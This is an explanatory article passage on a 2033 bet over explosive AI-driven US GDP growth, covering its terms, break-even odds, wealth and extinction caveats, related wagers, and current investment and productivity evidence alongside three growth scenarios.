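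A bet with a closer deadline can reward people for being right. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms that Benjamin Moll and four others agreed on in August. Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill staked a total of $60,000 on fast growth. Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it, including $200,000 from Ho.

The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, official US GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest quarterly figure recorded at least a year earlier. A rebound from a recession therefore doesn't count, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth.

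The extreme scenario would probably meet this test in early 2030, but the substantial scenario would fall far short. The extreme scenario's 15.4% logarithmic growth equals 16.6% ordinary growth, or about 16% per person after allowing for population growth.

At odds of four to one, the probability *p* at which neither side expects to gain is given by

*p* × $240,000 = (1 − *p*) × $60,000

so *p* is 20%. This doesn't mean that anyone thinks the probability is 20%. The bet only suggests that one side thinks it is higher and the other thinks it is lower. If MacAskill believed it was 30%, he would expect to gain $5,000 on his $10,000 stake. If Moll believed it was 1%, he would expect to gain $9,500 from the same bet. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a post on an economics blog, sides with Moll. The 20% is a price agreed by a handful of people, and it would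 be a mistake to treat it as a market forecast.

These limits on the bettors' beliefs hold only if a dollar is worth the same to them in both futures. The terms adjust payments for inflation but not for people's wealth. If fast growth made the bettors so rich that an extra dollar was worth half as much to them, the break-even probability would rise from 20% to 33%, and someone who thought fast growth had a 25% chance should bet against it. For a person who expected AI to take their job, a dollar would be worth more in the fast-growth future, and the break-even probability would be below 20%.

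MacAskill's winnings from the bet would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. The money would arrive only after growth had exploded, when it might be too late to do much good or more urgently needed than ever, and nobody could collect it if AI had killed everyone. A person who expected either explosive growth or extinction would therefore have less reason to take the bet than their forecast suggests.

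Bettors may also want publicity or simply enjoy the bet. Readers of the economist Bryan Caplan's blog, Bet On It, asked whether the stakes in an earlier wager of $5,000 against $1,000 reflected beliefs at all. One of them also asked what would happen if AI made goods so cheap that GDP failed to show how much more people were producing. Official statistics adjust for falling prices, but they might do so badly if products changed very quickly. A different wager, described in the blog's *Explosive Growth Bet*, partly avoids this problem. Matthew Barnett wins if, by 2043, either world output or world energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30%.

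The losers might also not pay, since the 2033 bet has no escrow and relies on the bettors' reputations. More people seem to have joined since August. In November, EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) listed Patel on the fast-growth side and the economist Robin Hanson on the other. It reported that Moll could lose $80,000 or win $20,000, twice the August amounts at the same odds.

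The bet won't fully settle the argument. If growth first passed 15% in 2035, Moll would win, but his and Imas's claim about the next 10 to 15 years would be wrong.

### Growth so far

So far, AI has affected US growth mainly through investment. EconoTimes cites a report that AI-related capital spending contributed 1.39 percentage points to growth in the year to September 2026. A figure like this overstates AI's contribution to GDP if it leaves out imports. If a company buys $1 billion of foreign chips, investment and imports both rise by $1 billion, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP.

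Spending on data centres can raise GDP even if the AI they run turns out to be useless. Evidence that AI is changing long-run growth would have to come from productivity, and there is little so far. Wolfers (2026) wrote in late November, in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt*, that "we're still waiting for AI's productivity boom". *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns against reading too much into current figures. It notes that the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares official budget forecasts, added an AI productivity gain to its baseline for the first time in February 2026.

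McCrory discussed the delay with the Harvard economist Jason Furman in September. According to 赵's *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*, McCrory said companies first have to reorganise their data and their work, which costs money before it brings any benefit. He estimated that current models, used as people already use them, could add 1.8 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker if the gains spread through the economy over the next decade. Furman replied that the tasks AI can't do might limit the total gain.

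Weak productivity figures are what all three of the Anthropic Institute's scenarios would lead one to expect in 2026. Each starts with AI doing only 1.4% of the economy's work in the middle of the year, which raises productivity by 0.25% to 0.4%, too little to pick out from ordinary fluctuations. After that, the model's equations give these shares of work done with AI:

| | Mid-2026 | January 2028 | January 2030 |
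|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.4% | 2.2% | 4% |
| Substantial | 1.4% | 3.9% | 12% |
| Extreme | 1.4% | 7.5% | 30% |

The same equations imply that the US economy would grow about 2.3% during 2027 in the modest scenario, 3.3% in the substantial one and 6–7% in the extreme one. An ordinary boom or recession could hide the difference between the first two. But growth near 3% in 2027 would be strong evidence against the extreme scenario, at least on its published timetable.
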